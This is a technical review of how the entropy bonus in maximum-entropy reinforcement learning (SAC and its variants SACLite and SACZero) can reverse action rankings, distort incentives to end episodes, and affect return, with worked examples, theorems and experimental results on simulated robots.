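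This depends on the target entropy suiting the task. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) reports a shooting task with 300 discrete actions where automatic tuning had the opposite effect. Each hit reduced the number of optimal actions left, and so the entropy the agent could collect afterwards. The tuning rule aimed for half the maximum entropy, equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 17 actions. The entropy term outweighed the task reward, and the target entropy had to come down to a tenth or a fifth of the maximum. As in the toy problem, the soft objective penalised progress into states with fewer good actions.

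### Scaling the rewards

Zhang and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the example depends on α = 1. First, multiplying every reward by α preserves the effect. At α = 0.2, the rewards become 0.2 for success, −4 for a miss and −0.2 for the bad route. Every soft Q-value is then a fifth of its original size, and the exact policy still goes the wrong way 57 per cent of the time.

Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so a designer cannot tell whether α = 0.2 is safe without knowing the size of the rewards. But a failure at α = 0.2 when the rewards are scaled down, so that choosing the right route is worth only 0.4, does not mean that the original problem also fails at that temperature.

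Designers choose this ratio in practice. In the first version of SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a factor they tuned for each task. The factor was 5 for four of their simulated robots and 10 or 20 for two versions of a humanoid. These settings are equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 with unscaled rewards. At any of these temperatures, an exact agent would take the right route in the original toy problem.

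### Changing the reward on the bad side

The second reply changes only the bad side's reward. It relies on a proof by Zhang and colleagues that, at any positive temperature, the ranking reverses when this reward falls within a certain range. With the toy problem's band, that range is 1 − α ln 10 to 1. At α = 1 it runs from −1.30 to 1, which includes the original reward of −1. At α = 0.2 it runs from 0.54 to 1.

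If α is 0.2 and the bad route earns 0.6, the exact policy still goes the wrong way 57 per cent of the time, but its average reward is 0.77 out of a possible 1. If the agent takes the mean action instead, it earns 0.6. This reply is better evidence than the first that lowering the temperature cannot rule out a reversal, because it leaves the reward for success at 1. But it gives much less information about how bad the reversal will be.

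The width of the interval limits the reward lost by taking the bad route to 2.3 at α = 1 and 0.46 at α = 0.2. The difference of 2 in the original example is close to the maximum for its band and temperature. Reproducing that difference at α = 0.2 would require a successful band about 2,200 times narrower.

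## How does the bonus change whether an agent ends an episode?

Both routes in the six-state example take two steps, so the agent collects the entropy bonus equally often on either one. In many control tasks, however, the agent's actions determine how long the episode lasts. A robot arm may finish early by reaching its goal, and a walking robot may end its episode by falling over. A bonus for every step then changes the agent's incentive to end the episode.

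SAC's critic networks assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. *OASIS* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, uses the standard training target for these networks, which leaves out both later rewards and later entropy when a transition ends the episode. The entropy bonus therefore changes the value of continuing but not the value of stopping.

### The five-node chain

Yu and colleagues isolated this effect with a row of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0 and moves one node left or right at each step, except that a left move at node 0 leaves it there. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05 until the agent reaches node 4, which ends the episode. Commands from −1 up to 0.8 move the agent left, and those from 0.8 to 1, a tenth of the range, move it right. The best plan is to move right four times, for a total penalty of at most 0.20.

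At α = 0.2, a near-random policy earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so an agent that wanders along the chain gains about 0.09 per step after subtracting the step penalty. Solving the soft Bellman equation for this chain with γ = 0.99 gives node 0 a value of about 8.9, while reaching the end is worth 0. At node 3, one move from the end, the MaxEnt-optimal policy moves right with probability around 10⁻²⁰.

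This depends on whether the entropy bonus exceeds the penalty of 0.05 per step, not on the narrow range for moving right. For a uniform policy, the bonus exceeds the penalty at any temperature above 0.07. Even if left and right each took up half the range, an agent that always turned back at node 3 could still collect a bonus of about 0.13 per step, more than twice the penalty.

### When entropy is negative

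When a policy is concentrated enough for its entropy to be negative, the bonus becomes a penalty on every step, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode. Suppose a balancing robot receives a reward of 0.2 per step while upright, and only commands within a band of width 0.02 keep it there. Acting uniformly over that band gives an entropy of −3.91. At α = 0.1, staying upright therefore scores 0.2 − 0.39 = −0.19 per step, so the MaxEnt-optimal policy lets the robot fall, which ends the episode.

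Yu and colleagues point out that this can happen from the start of training if the action range is narrower than 1, because even a uniform policy then has negative entropy. They call the effect "reward inflation" in both directions.

With automatic temperature tuning, the bonus can change sign during training. A new policy with actions between −1 and 1 is often close to uniform and has positive entropy, whereas the usual target entropy is −1 per action dimension. The agent may therefore end episodes too rarely early in training and too often later. The later error is often smaller because the temperature α has usually fallen by then.

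### When no state is terminal

If an episode never ends, adding a constant b to the reward for every step raises the value of every state by b/(1 − γ). All actions gain equally, so their ranking stays the same. If the episode ends after n more steps, the gain is b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. With b = 0.14 and γ = 0.99, an endless episode gains 14 and one with four steps left gains 0.55.

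Yu and colleagues checked this by making node 4 an ordinary state, where the agent can stay without penalty by continuing to choose right. SAC learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the maximum possible. When time ran out, the critics still included the value of the next state, so the 50-step limit did not count as an ending. *OASIS* treats time limits the same way.

Removing the terminal state neutralises only the part of the bonus that is the same everywhere. Staying at node 4 requires a command from a tenth of the range at every step, which at α = 0.2 scores 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.32 per step, while wandering near node 0 scores about 0.09. At that fixed α, the MaxEnt-optimal policy would therefore avoid node 4 even without a terminal state. Yu and colleagues ran this version only with automatic tuning, which can lower α until staying at the goal scores higher.

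### SACLite and SACZero

Yu and colleagues proposed two changes to SAC. SACLite keeps the actor's entropy term (their "entropy cost") but drops the entropy reward from the critics' targets, so the critics learn plain Q-values. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so the reward averages about zero and largely stops giving the agent an incentive to prolong episodes or cut them short.

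SACZero does not remove the preference for states where the policy can be more random. In the six-state example, subtracting a constant would lower the values of both second states by the same amount, so the bad side's value would still be 0.30 higher, whereas SACLite would rank the good side higher.

On the original chain, with α fixed, SAC made almost no progress in 50,000 steps, and its value estimates kept rising. SACLite and SACZero learned the task with otherwise identical settings. Exploration is also difficult on this chain, since a uniformly random agent would need over 9,000 steps on average to reach node 4. But SACLite and SACZero faced the same difficulty, so the entropy reward is the better explanation for SAC's failure. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually reached a perfect success rate, but it needed more data than the other two.

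### A walker that does the splits

Yu and colleagues then tested the three methods on larger simulated tasks, nine runs each, with automatic tuning and a starting temperature of 1. In one task, a two-legged robot has to walk across uneven ground. The robot earns up to 300 points for covering the whole distance and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the episode.

After two million steps, SAC was still behind SACLite and SACZero. In one failure, the robot did the splits and stayed on the ground without moving forward. This behaviour began just after one million steps, when most episodes started to reach their 1,600-step limit. In this position, the robot avoided the penalty for falling and kept collecting the entropy bonus.

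The penalty alone could lead a robot to avoid moving, but SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and soon stopped behaving this way, so the entropy reward is a likely cause. The bonus started to fade at about 1.2 million steps and was very small by two million, yet the policy took a long time to recover. Its bad behaviour was left over from early training, whereas in the six-state example the bad choice is optimal under the MaxEnt objective.

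The results across the main groups of tasks were mixed:

| Tasks | Can episodes end early? | SACLite compared with SAC | SACZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bipedal walkers | Yes | Better on both | Better than SAC on the easier one, behind SACLite on the harder one |
| Four Fetch robot-arm tasks | No | Much better on two | Level with SACLite on pushing, behind it on sliding and on pick-and-place |
| Four MuJoCo locomotion tasks | In three of them | No clear difference overall | Better than SAC only on HalfCheetah |
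| Eight DeepMind Control tasks | No | Much better on three, about the same on five | No better than SAC overall |
| Six Safety Gym tasks | No | Learned faster on four; on the other two, SAC struggled and missed the safety limit | Similar to SACLite |

The entropy reward made little difference on the locomotion tasks, which are standard benchmarks for SAC, even though most of these tasks end when the robot falls. This may be because the tasks already reward the robot for staying up and moving, so an incentive to prolong the episode encourages the same behavior. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

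They also tried a lower starting temperature of 0.1 on some tasks. This helped SAC on the easier bipedal walker and on a lunar lander, but hurt SACLite on the harder walker and SACZero on a car-racing task. They concluded that some tasks need a high temperature early on for exploration. SACLite can use one without adding a large entropy reward to its value estimates.

### Shifting targets and distorted rewards

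The incentive to prolong episodes cannot explain the poor results on the Fetch tasks, because those tasks have no terminal states. Yu and colleagues propose two other causes.

One problem is that the average entropy reward changes during training, so the values the critics must learn keep changing too. The shift can be large compared with the task reward. In the Fetch experiments, the discount factor was 0.98 and the task reward was clipped to between −1 and 1, so the return had to lie between −50 and 50. At the starting temperature of α = 1, a uniform policy's entropy adds about 35 to the value of a state for each action dimension. Most of that has to disappear from the critics' estimates as the policy narrows and α falls. Even if the critics always ranked actions correctly, they would have to keep relearning the overall level of the values.

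The other proposed cause is that the entropy reward makes some behaviour look better for the task than it is, as in the ranking reversal.

SACZero helps to separate drift from reward distortion, because subtracting the average removes most of the drift but leaves the differences between states. On the Fetch pushing task, SACZero did as well as SACLite, which suggests that drift was the main problem. On sliding and pick-and-place, it did worse than SACLite, so distorted rewards probably mattered too. On the DeepMind Control tasks, SACZero was generally no better than SAC, which again suggests distortion.

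The comparison is indirect. A moving average can lag behind a fast change in entropy, and no experiment tested whether SAC's critics ranked particular actions wrongly. The comparison is reasonable evidence that both problems occur, but weaker evidence of how much each mattered in a given task.

The Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot pursues goals while avoiding hazards, are mainly evidence of drift. Yu and colleagues allowed an average of one safety violation per 2,000 steps, or one every two full-length episodes. They balanced safety against the task with an automatically adjusted weight, so the critics' targets were already shifting before entropy added another source of change. SAC had trouble meeting the limit on the two pushing tasks, while SACZero met it on all six and performed about as well as SACLite. Violations did not end the episode, so the experiment did not test what happens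 when a safety failure stops the agent from collecting entropy.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether dropping the entropy reward makes a policy less robust. They trained agents to cross a square area, then tested them with an L-shaped obstacle added. Over 500 test episodes, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46. The maximum without the obstacle was about 10.3. In a separate test, SACLite also scored well when an adversarial term penalised its less random behaviour. These results suggest that the actor entropy term can provide some robustness by itself, but the obstacle test covered only one simple task.

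Most of these experiments tuned α automatically, and it usually became small before training ended. They therefore mainly show how entropy affects learning, including behavior that persists after the bonus fades. The chain with a fixed temperature is the clearest case in which the optimal policy itself causes the problem.

### Later evidence on actor-only entropy

These results date from 2022, when there was little other evidence. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel had compared the two uses of entropy on six Atari games and found that including the entropy reward worked about as well, or possibly better.

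Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) came closer to SACLite in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their method, RLPD, adapts SAC to learn from stored data as well as new experience, and they recommend leaving entropy out of the critics' targets as a starting point. They tested this on the hardest task from each of three groups: moving a ball with a robot hand, guiding a simulated ant through a large maze, and making a humanoid walk using only camera images. Adding entropy to the targets worsened results on all three. They kept it for 12 ordinary locomotion tasks, the type of problem where Yu and colleagues had found little difference.

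The ant maze resembles the chain. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode then ends. RLPD starts with α = 1, at which a uniform policy earns an entropy bonus of 0.69 per step for each action dimension. If the targets include entropy, two more steps in the maze can be worth more than reaching the goal. But entropy in the targets also hurt performance in the robot-hand tasks, where episodes never end early, so the incentive to keep going cannot be the whole explanation.

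Asad and colleagues tested the same change with discrete actions by removing entropy from the critic of a discrete version of SAC while keeping it in the actor. They ran the versions with and without critic entropy five times on each of 20 Atari games, and removing it improved performance substantially. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, the version without critic entropy scored 0.92, compared with 0.68 for PPO and 0.78 for DQN, a standard value-based method. The change also helped on 20 other video games with larger sets of actions.

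Removing entropy from the actor too brought the score down to about zero, so the actor entropy term was essential in this algorithm. But some of the alternatives Asad and colleagues tested, which penalise large changes to the policy, scored well with no entropy when they made ten policy updates at a time.

On a subset of games, SAC also did well with entropy in both the reward and the actor's objective when the researchers chose a good fixed temperature for each game. The poor results came from combining the entropy reward with automatic tuning. This weakens the case against the entropy reward, but the actor-only version still has the advantage of not needing a separately tuned temperature for every game.

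Their theory gives less support. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they bound how far the learned policy's soft value can be from the MaxEnt optimum when the actor and critic use different temperatures. Ignoring constants, the part of the bound caused by the mismatch is

|α_actor − α_critic| ln A / (1 − γ)³

With ten actions, γ = 0.99, an actor temperature of 0.2 and no critic entropy, the bound is about 460,000. No soft value in the paper's setting can exceed 146, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. It also applies to the distance from the MaxEnt optimum, and a policy far from that optimum could still earn a high return.

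*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects using camera images. The researchers tried entropy in both the actor and the critic, and found that using it in the actor alone generally worked well and was easier to tune. They offer this as practical advice, without a numerical comparison. Their optional critic bonus is zero when the policy has the desired amount of randomness, much as SACZero centres its bonus on the average.

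Their recommended policy also uses the same amount of random noise in every state. With such a policy, an entropy reward would be the same everywhere, so it could make one state look better than another only by changing the value of ending the episode. The recommendation is therefore useful evidence about ease of tuning, but weak evidence about whether entropy misranks precise actions.

*EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in the other direction. The method combines a large policy that imitates demonstrations with a small one that adjusts the large policy's actions. By default, it uses entropy only when updating the small policy. On a task where a robot arm fits a tool onto a square peg, this worked poorly when there were too few demonstrations for imitation to succeed often. A version with entropy in the critic's target learned an almost perfect policy even when imitation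 alone succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

That result comes from only three runs on one task. The successful version also sampled among candidate actions in proportion to an exponential of their Q-values, instead of always taking the one with the highest Q-value, and this may have caused some or all of the improvement. Still, the task requires precision, so the result suggests that adding entropy to the critic need not prevent an agent from learning precise actions, and may accompany better exploration when good data are scarce.

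Many practitioners still use the original targets. *OASIS* uses them, and so does *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) Algorithm*, part of the documentation for the robot-learning library RLinf. RLinf's example settings keep the bonus small, with a starting temperature of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. At those values, a uniform policy over four commands, each between −1 and 1, could collect a total discounted entropy bonus of only about 0.14 over an endless episode.

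RLinf also lets users include the next state's value in the critics' targets after a true termination. Ending an episode then no longer removes the estimated future entropy bonus, so the agent has less reason to avoid finishing. But the targets also keep the estimated task rewards that would have followed, which can hide how much reward the agent loses by falling.

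## In which problems does the reversal occur, and how large can the loss be?

The six-state example and the five-node chain are individual problems with hand-picked numbers. Zhang and colleagues also prove a general result: adding certain states to a problem with continuous actions can mislead the MaxEnt-optimal policy without changing which policy has the highest return. In a standard control engineering problem, however, no temperature produces a reversal. The difference depends on how much the later entropy varies from one next state to another.

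### Inserting states into a problem

Zhang and colleagues call their construction the *entropic bifurcation extension*. It changes the agent's behaviour in one chosen state, s, in five steps:

1. For every state s′ that can follow s, add a new state m just before it.
2. Redirect the transitions out of s. An action that used to lead to s′ now leads to m, with the same probability.
3. Give m its own range of actions, containing two separate intervals, A₁ and A₂.
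4. Let every action in A₁ lead on to s′, and every action in A₂ lead to a new terminal state.
5. Choose a reward r_T for reaching that terminal state. All the original rewards stay as they were.

A₁ is therefore a way back into the original problem, and A₂ is an exit from it. If every action in A₁ earns the same reward r₁, each interval has a single soft Q-value:

Q₁ = r₁ + γ V_soft(s′)

Q₂ = γ r_T

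The integrand in the softened maximum is constant within each interval, so the soft value has the same two-term form as in the reversal condition:

V_soft(m) = α ln( |A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α) )

The designer can use this formula to give m almost any soft value v. The value always exceeds Q₁ + α ln|A₁|, so a low target requires a narrow way back, with |A₁| below exp((v − Q₁)/α). The terminal reward then follows from solving for Q₂:

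r_T = (α/γ) ln( (exp(v/α) − |A₁| exp(Q₁/α)) / |A₂| )

A high target requires wide intervals instead. If the exit must stay worse than the way back, the soft value can exceed Q₁ by at most α times the logarithm of the total width.

An agent that maximises return ignores the widths and takes the way back whenever that gives a higher return than the exit. The extra step would discount later rewards once more, but Zhang and colleagues cancel this extra discount by setting r₁ to (1 − γ)V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest return available from s′. If V(s′) is 10 and γ is 0.99, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 in the inserted state and then a discounted return of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, for a total of 10.

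### A worked extension

Suppose that steering left in state s leads to a state worth 10, and steering right leads to one worth 8. Each side takes up half of the range from −1 to 1. The agent has no further choices, so return and soft value agree in both next states. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the MaxEnt-optimal policy goes left with odds of 7.2 to 1. The following extension reverses its preference:

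| Inserted state | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the way back | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Width of the exit | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| Value of the exit (Q₂) | 5.80 | 6.90 |
| Highest return | 10 | 8 |
| Soft value at α = 1 | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| Soft value at α = 0.5 | 8.06 | 7.80 |

At α = 1, the agent now goes right with odds of 2.7 to 1. Going left still offers the higher return, because the exits are worse than the ways back on both sides.

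The chosen numbers give the intended result only near one temperature. At α = 0.5, with the same widths and terminal rewards, the left side ranks first again. To lower the left side's soft value from 10 to 7 at α = 0.2, the way back would have to be narrower than e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

This extension also lowers the soft value of s from 10.0 to 8.2, which could change the agent's decisions earlier in the episode. The designer can prevent that by adding the difference, about 1.8, to the soft values of both inserted states. The right side then needs a soft value of 9.8 although its highest return is 8, which requires an action range more than 6 wide. Zhang and colleagues allow inserted states to have any action range, but a real motor has fixed limits.

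### The lemmas and the theorem

Two lemmas extend this procedure to other problems. The first, *backward compatibility*, starts from the policy that the designer wants the agent to follow in s. For any such policy π and any soft value v, the designer can set

Q_soft(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + v

Integrating exp(Q_soft/α) over the actions gives exp(v/α), because π integrates to one. The soft value of s is therefore v, and the Boltzmann policy at s is π. If v equals the original soft value of s, the agent has no reason to behave differently in the states that lead to s.

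The second lemma, *forward compatibility*, shows that the values the first lemma requires can be achieved. Whatever the soft value of s′, some choice of interval widths and terminal reward gives the inserted state any desired soft value.

Zhang and colleagues derive their main theorem from these lemmas. For any state s and any distribution over its actions, some extension makes this distribution MaxEnt-optimal in s and leaves the optimal policy unchanged in all other original states. With the compensating reward r₁, the policy with the highest return also stays the same.

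A corollary applies the extension to every state at once. According to this corollary, there is an extended problem in which the true optimum earns J⁺, the return of the best policy in the original problem, while the MaxEnt-optimal policy earns only J⁻, the return of the worst.

### Which parts of the theorem hold

The theorem shows that a designer who knows the temperature can build misleading problems, but it does not show that such problems are common. The designer chooses the widths and rewards of the inserted states to produce the reversal, and the proof gives no reason to expect similar ones in a real vehicle or robot.

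The claim about "any distribution" is also too strong. The soft Q-value of an action depends only on its immediate reward and where it leads. If two actions earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, they also lead to the same inserted state, so the MaxEnt-optimal policy must give them equal density. In the six-state example, every negative first action leads to the good state, so an extension could change how often the agent picks a negative number but could not make −0.7 more likely than −0.2.

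Finite soft Q-values also give every action a positive density. The MaxEnt-optimal policy can approach a deterministic policy but never match it exactly.

Random transitions cause a further problem. If an action can lead to several next states, the inserted values must satisfy one equation for every action a:

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V_soft(m) = Q_soft(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each with its own m, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues instead set V_soft(m) to Q_soft(s, a)/P(s′|s, a). This cannot be right in general, because it gives the same inserted state a different value for each action that leads there. It also omits the immediate reward and the discount factor. Averaging these values over n possible next states gives n times the intended Q-value.

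The correct equations sometimes have no solution. Suppose three steering commands earn the same reward and lead to one of the same two next states, reaching the first with probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The middle command's soft Q-value is then halfway between the other two, whatever values the designer gives the inserted states, so no extension can make it the single most likely command.

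With deterministic transitions, the repair is simply to set V_soft(m) to (Q_soft(s, a) − r(s, a))/γ. The theorem then holds for any positive density, provided each action leads to a different next state. Many vehicles nearly meet this condition, since each steering command produces a slightly different heading. In other problems, the theorem holds only for distributions whose soft Q-values solve the equations.

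A weaker result than the full theorem covers many more problems. If two actions lead to the next states with different probabilities, a designer can choose inserted values that rank either one above the other by any margin, even if that puts a bad action above a good one. Adding a suitable constant to all the inserted values then restores the soft value of s without changing the ranking.

The corollary also needs a correction. The compensating reward r₁ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave optimally afterwards, but an agent that behaves badly collects it as well. The MaxEnt-optimal policy also sometimes takes the exits. Its return in the extended problem is therefore not generally J⁻.

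The loss can still be arbitrarily large. Suppose α = 1 and the designer makes an exit 1,000 times wider while lowering its value by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The soft value and the probability of leaving stay the same, but the agent gets 6.9 less each time it takes that exit. Repeating this change lowers the agent's return without limit, while the best policy avoids the exits and loses nothing.

### Linear dynamics with quadratic cost

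Engineers often model a system near its target with *linear-quadratic control*. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, perhaps with a random disturbance, and the cost is quadratic in both. Without an entropy bonus, the best controller applies an action proportional to the distance from the target.

Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove that the optimal policy for the discounted version with an entropy bonus is a Gaussian centred on the classical controller's action, with the same spread in every state. It is optimal among a broad class of random policies, not only Gaussians, and the result holds for disturbances with any distribution that has zero mean and finite variance.

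The one-dimensional case shows why. Let the system be x′ = ax + bu + w, where x is the state, u is the action and w is a disturbance. The reward is −(qx² + ru²), with positive weights q and r. Suppose the soft value has the form −Px² plus a constant. The soft Q-value is then

Q_soft(x, u) = −qx² − ru² − γP(ax + bu)² + constant

For a given x, this is a downward parabola in u. Completing the square gives

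Q_soft(x, u) = −M(u + Kx)² + terms without u

where M = r + γb²P and K = γabP/M. The Boltzmann policy is proportional to exp(−M(u + Kx)²/α), which is a Gaussian with mean −Kx and variance α/(2M).

The softened maximum of this parabola is its peak plus (α/2) ln(πα/M), where π is the number 3.14…. This extra term does not depend on x, so the soft value has the assumed form. The equation for P is the same as without entropy, so the temperature α does not affect P, K or M. It affects only the spread of the policy and the constant.

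Take the simplest system, x′ = x + u, with cost x² + u² and no discounting. The equation for P becomes

P = 1 + P − P²/(1 + P)

This simplifies to P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618. The gain K is P/(1 + P) = 0.618, so the average action moves the state about 62 per cent of the way to zero. M is 2.618, which makes the variance α/5.236, or about 0.19α.

A random error e in the action adds e² to the immediate cost and, by shifting the next state, Pe² to later costs. The average extra cost is therefore M times the variance, or exactly α/2 per step. At α = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.20 and the extra cost is 0.1 per step. The agent can avoid this extra cost by taking the mean action, which is the classical controller's action.

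The result also holds with more dimensions. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues imply an extra cost of α/2 per step for each action dimension, whatever the dynamics and cost weights. The policy spreads more in directions where errors add less cost.

The ranking never reverses, because the policy has the same entropy in every state. Every action leads to the same later entropy, so the entropy reward adds the same constant to every action's soft Q-value. Penalizing errors more heavily narrows the policy equally in all states. A need for precision therefore does not cause a reversal unless the agent can also reach states that need less precision, as it could in the six-state example.

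Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, had already found the same pattern in continuous time. For a one-dimensional system, they proved that a solution to the problem with entropy gives a solution to the classical problem, and vice versa. The two solutions have the same average action. The lost reward is α/(2ρ), where ρ is the continuous-time discount rate, which corresponds to a loss of α/2 per unit of time. This loss does not depend on the dynamics or the reward weights.

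The system can also become noisier when the agent acts more forcefully. In that case the optimal policy has a smaller spread, but the spread is still the same in every state.

Wang and colleagues note that the optimal policy remains Gaussian in a broader class of problems, where the dynamics are linear in the action and the reward is quadratic in it, but both can depend nonlinearly on the state. The policy's standard deviation can then vary between states, so reversals are no longer ruled out. If errors are penalized 100 times as heavily in one state as in another, the standard deviation there is a tenth as large. At α = 0.2, this reduces the entropy bonus by 0.46, the same reduction as confining a command to a tenth of its range.

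Many real systems are close to linear only near their target. A drone's control policy may have nearly the same entropy in every state while the drone hovers and makes small corrections. The linear approximation fails when the drone's motors reach their limits or it is about to hit something, and in those situations only a few actions may work.

### A limit on the loss with finitely many actions

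When an agent chooses from a finite set of actions, the temperature limits how much return it can lose. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) prove this in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* for a large family of penalties subtracted from the reward at each step. If the penalty always lies between L and U, the policy that is optimal with the penalty loses at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) of return from any starting state.

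For MaxEnt methods, the penalty is −α times the entropy. With |A| actions, it lies between −α ln|A| and 0, so the bound is

loss ≤ α ln|A| / (1 − γ)

The loss is at most α ln|A| per step, so the total discounted loss over an infinite run is at most α ln|A|/(1 − γ). For ten actions, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 46.

Some problems come close to this limit. Suppose the agent chooses once between two endless routes, each with ten actions per step. On the first route, one action earns 1 and any other leads to disaster. On the second, every action earns 0.6. At a temperature of 0.2, the second route's entropy bonus is 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 per step, which raises its soft reward to 1.06. The agent therefore almost always takes the second route and loses about 40 of a possible return of 100. At temperatures below 0.4/ln 10, or about 0.17, it prefers the first route.

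Müller and Cayci also give a lower bound on the loss for a fixed finite problem. It matches their upper bound apart from powers of 1/α, so the exponential rate exp(−Δ/α) is exact, where Δ is the smallest amount of return that an agent can lose by taking one wrong action and behaving optimally afterwards.

The upper bound contains the factor (1/α)ᶜ, which can delay the improvement until α is very small. If there are ten actions, a single best action in every state, a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.99, then c is ln 10/0.01, or about 230. With Δ = 1, the exponential does not outweigh this factor until α falls below about 0.0006. The loss may become small at much larger values of α, but the bound does not guarantee this at common settings such as 0.2.

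### Why continuous actions have no such limit

Geist and colleagues require the penalty to be bounded above and below. On a bounded action range, the entropy of a continuous policy has a maximum but no minimum, so the penalty −αH can be arbitrarily large. For a deterministic policy it is infinite. Comparing the MaxEnt-optimal policy with the best deterministic one therefore gives no upper bound on the loss.

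A comparison with a slightly random policy does give one. Suppose that an agent acting uniformly within a band of width w around the best action would lose ε of return per step on average. The MaxEnt-optimal policy scores at least as well as this one on the combined objective, and its entropy is at most ln W, where W is the width of the full range. Its average loss per step is therefore at most

ε + α ln(W/w)

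A wider band loses more return but less entropy, so the designer can choose the width that minimizes the total. Suppose the optimal plain Q-value falls by 50 times the squared error in the action in every state. With α = 0.2 and commands between −1 and 1, the best width is about 0.15, and the bound on the loss is 0.61 per step. A linear-quadratic problem with the same curvature and no limits on the action would lose only 0.1 per step.

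If the reward drops sharply outside a narrow band, w has to be small. In the two-interval problem that gave the reversal condition, the loss can come close to α ln(W/w), so the temperature and the action range alone don't bound it. But the loss grows slowly as the band narrows. At α = 0.2, making the band ten times narrower adds at most 0.46 to the loss per step for each command that must be precise.

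### The limit as the temperature goes to zero

Lowering the temperature α may reduce the loss, but *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that with continuous actions, the MaxEnt-optimal policy can fail to approach the best policy as α goes to zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues penalise a policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed reference policy. If the reference is uniform over a bounded range of actions, their objective equals the MaxEnt objective minus a constant at each step. As the temperature falls, the soft Q-values rise towards a limit they call *reference-optimal*. This limit counts only values that the reference policy has a positive probability of reaching, so it can be lower than the true optimum.

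One example has a single state and actions between 0 and 1. The action ½ gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0. The highest possible return is 1, but the soft value is 0 at every positive temperature, because a policy with a probability density selects exactly ½ with probability zero.

The limit would be correct if the band of successful actions had any positive width. With a width of 0.001, the MaxEnt-optimal policy would choose the band half the time at a temperature of about 0.14. With a width of one millionth, the temperature would have to be about 0.07. Real controllers cannot rely on an infinitely precise action, and Jhaveri and colleagues note that the two optima agree when the optimal Q-values are continuous in the action. The example matters mainly because it shows that a proof of convergence needs some condition on the problem.

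As the temperature α approaches zero, the policy may not converge to the right limit even when the values do. An error in the soft Q-values can shrink in proportion to the temperature, but the Boltzmann policy divides those values by the temperature, so the effect on the policy stays the same size. At the junction from Mohammadpour and colleagues, for example, moving to the state with nine actions has a soft Q-value α ln 9 higher than going straight to the end. The agent therefore favours that state by 9 to 1 at every positive temperature, and goes straight to the end 10 per cent of the time.

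This preference does not reduce the return, because all the routes are equally good. Müller and Cayci, like Jhaveri and colleagues, prove that in finite problems the policies converge to an optimal policy, so in the limit the entropy reward only breaks ties between optimal policies. The limit is the optimal policy with the highest total entropy or, if the reference policy is not uniform, the one closest to the reference policy.

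Jhaveri and colleagues remove the tie-breaking effect by using two temperatures. They compute the soft Q-values at a temperature σ and choose actions at a higher temperature τ, with σ shrinking faster than τ. At the junction, setting τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 cuts the odds against going straight to the end from 9:1 to about 1.2:1, so the agent goes straight 45 per cent of the time. This rises to 50 per cent as both temperatures approach zero. With a uniform reference policy, the method converges to choosing equally among the best actions in each state.

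The proof by Jhaveri and colleagues assumes that, in every state, the actions tied for the highest soft Q-value make up at least a fixed share of the reference policy. This condition is mild for finite action sets, but with continuous actions it excludes any state that has a single best steering angle or torque, since one exact value has a share of zero. Policies can converge without this condition, as in the linear-quadratic case, where the Gaussian narrows steadily onto the classical controller. They also give no rate of convergence for their policies, so the theorem can't be used to determine how low the temperature must be for a particular task.

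## Does the effect appear in simulated vehicles and robots?

Whether ordinary control tasks contain reversals depends on their rewards, dynamics and required precision, so only experiments can show how common reversals are. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at controlling a fast car, a drone and a four-legged robot, but better on the other three tasks.

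### The six tasks

| Task | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Steering and throttle | Penalties for distance from a moving goal and for leaving the track |
| Quadrotor | Four rotor speeds | Penalties for distance from a moving target and for tilting |
| Opencat (four-legged robot) | Eight joint commands | No formula given |
| Acrobot (two-link arm) | Torque at the elbow | Penalties for deviating from upright and for moving |
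| Obstacle2D | A move in the plane | Progress towards a goal, +500 for reaching it, −200 for hitting a wall |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Three joint torques | The standard benchmark reward for hopping forward |

The car has to follow a quarter circle of radius 10. It starts at a speed of 3, in a position where it must steer correctly at once to join the track. The simulation includes tyre slip, so the car responds to steering less directly at speed. If d is the distance to the goal and R is the car's distance from the centre of the circle, the reward per step is

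r = −d − 0.3 |R² − 10²|

The paper's appendix prints the second term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty. As a penalty, it subtracts 6.3 per step when the car is one unit outside the track.

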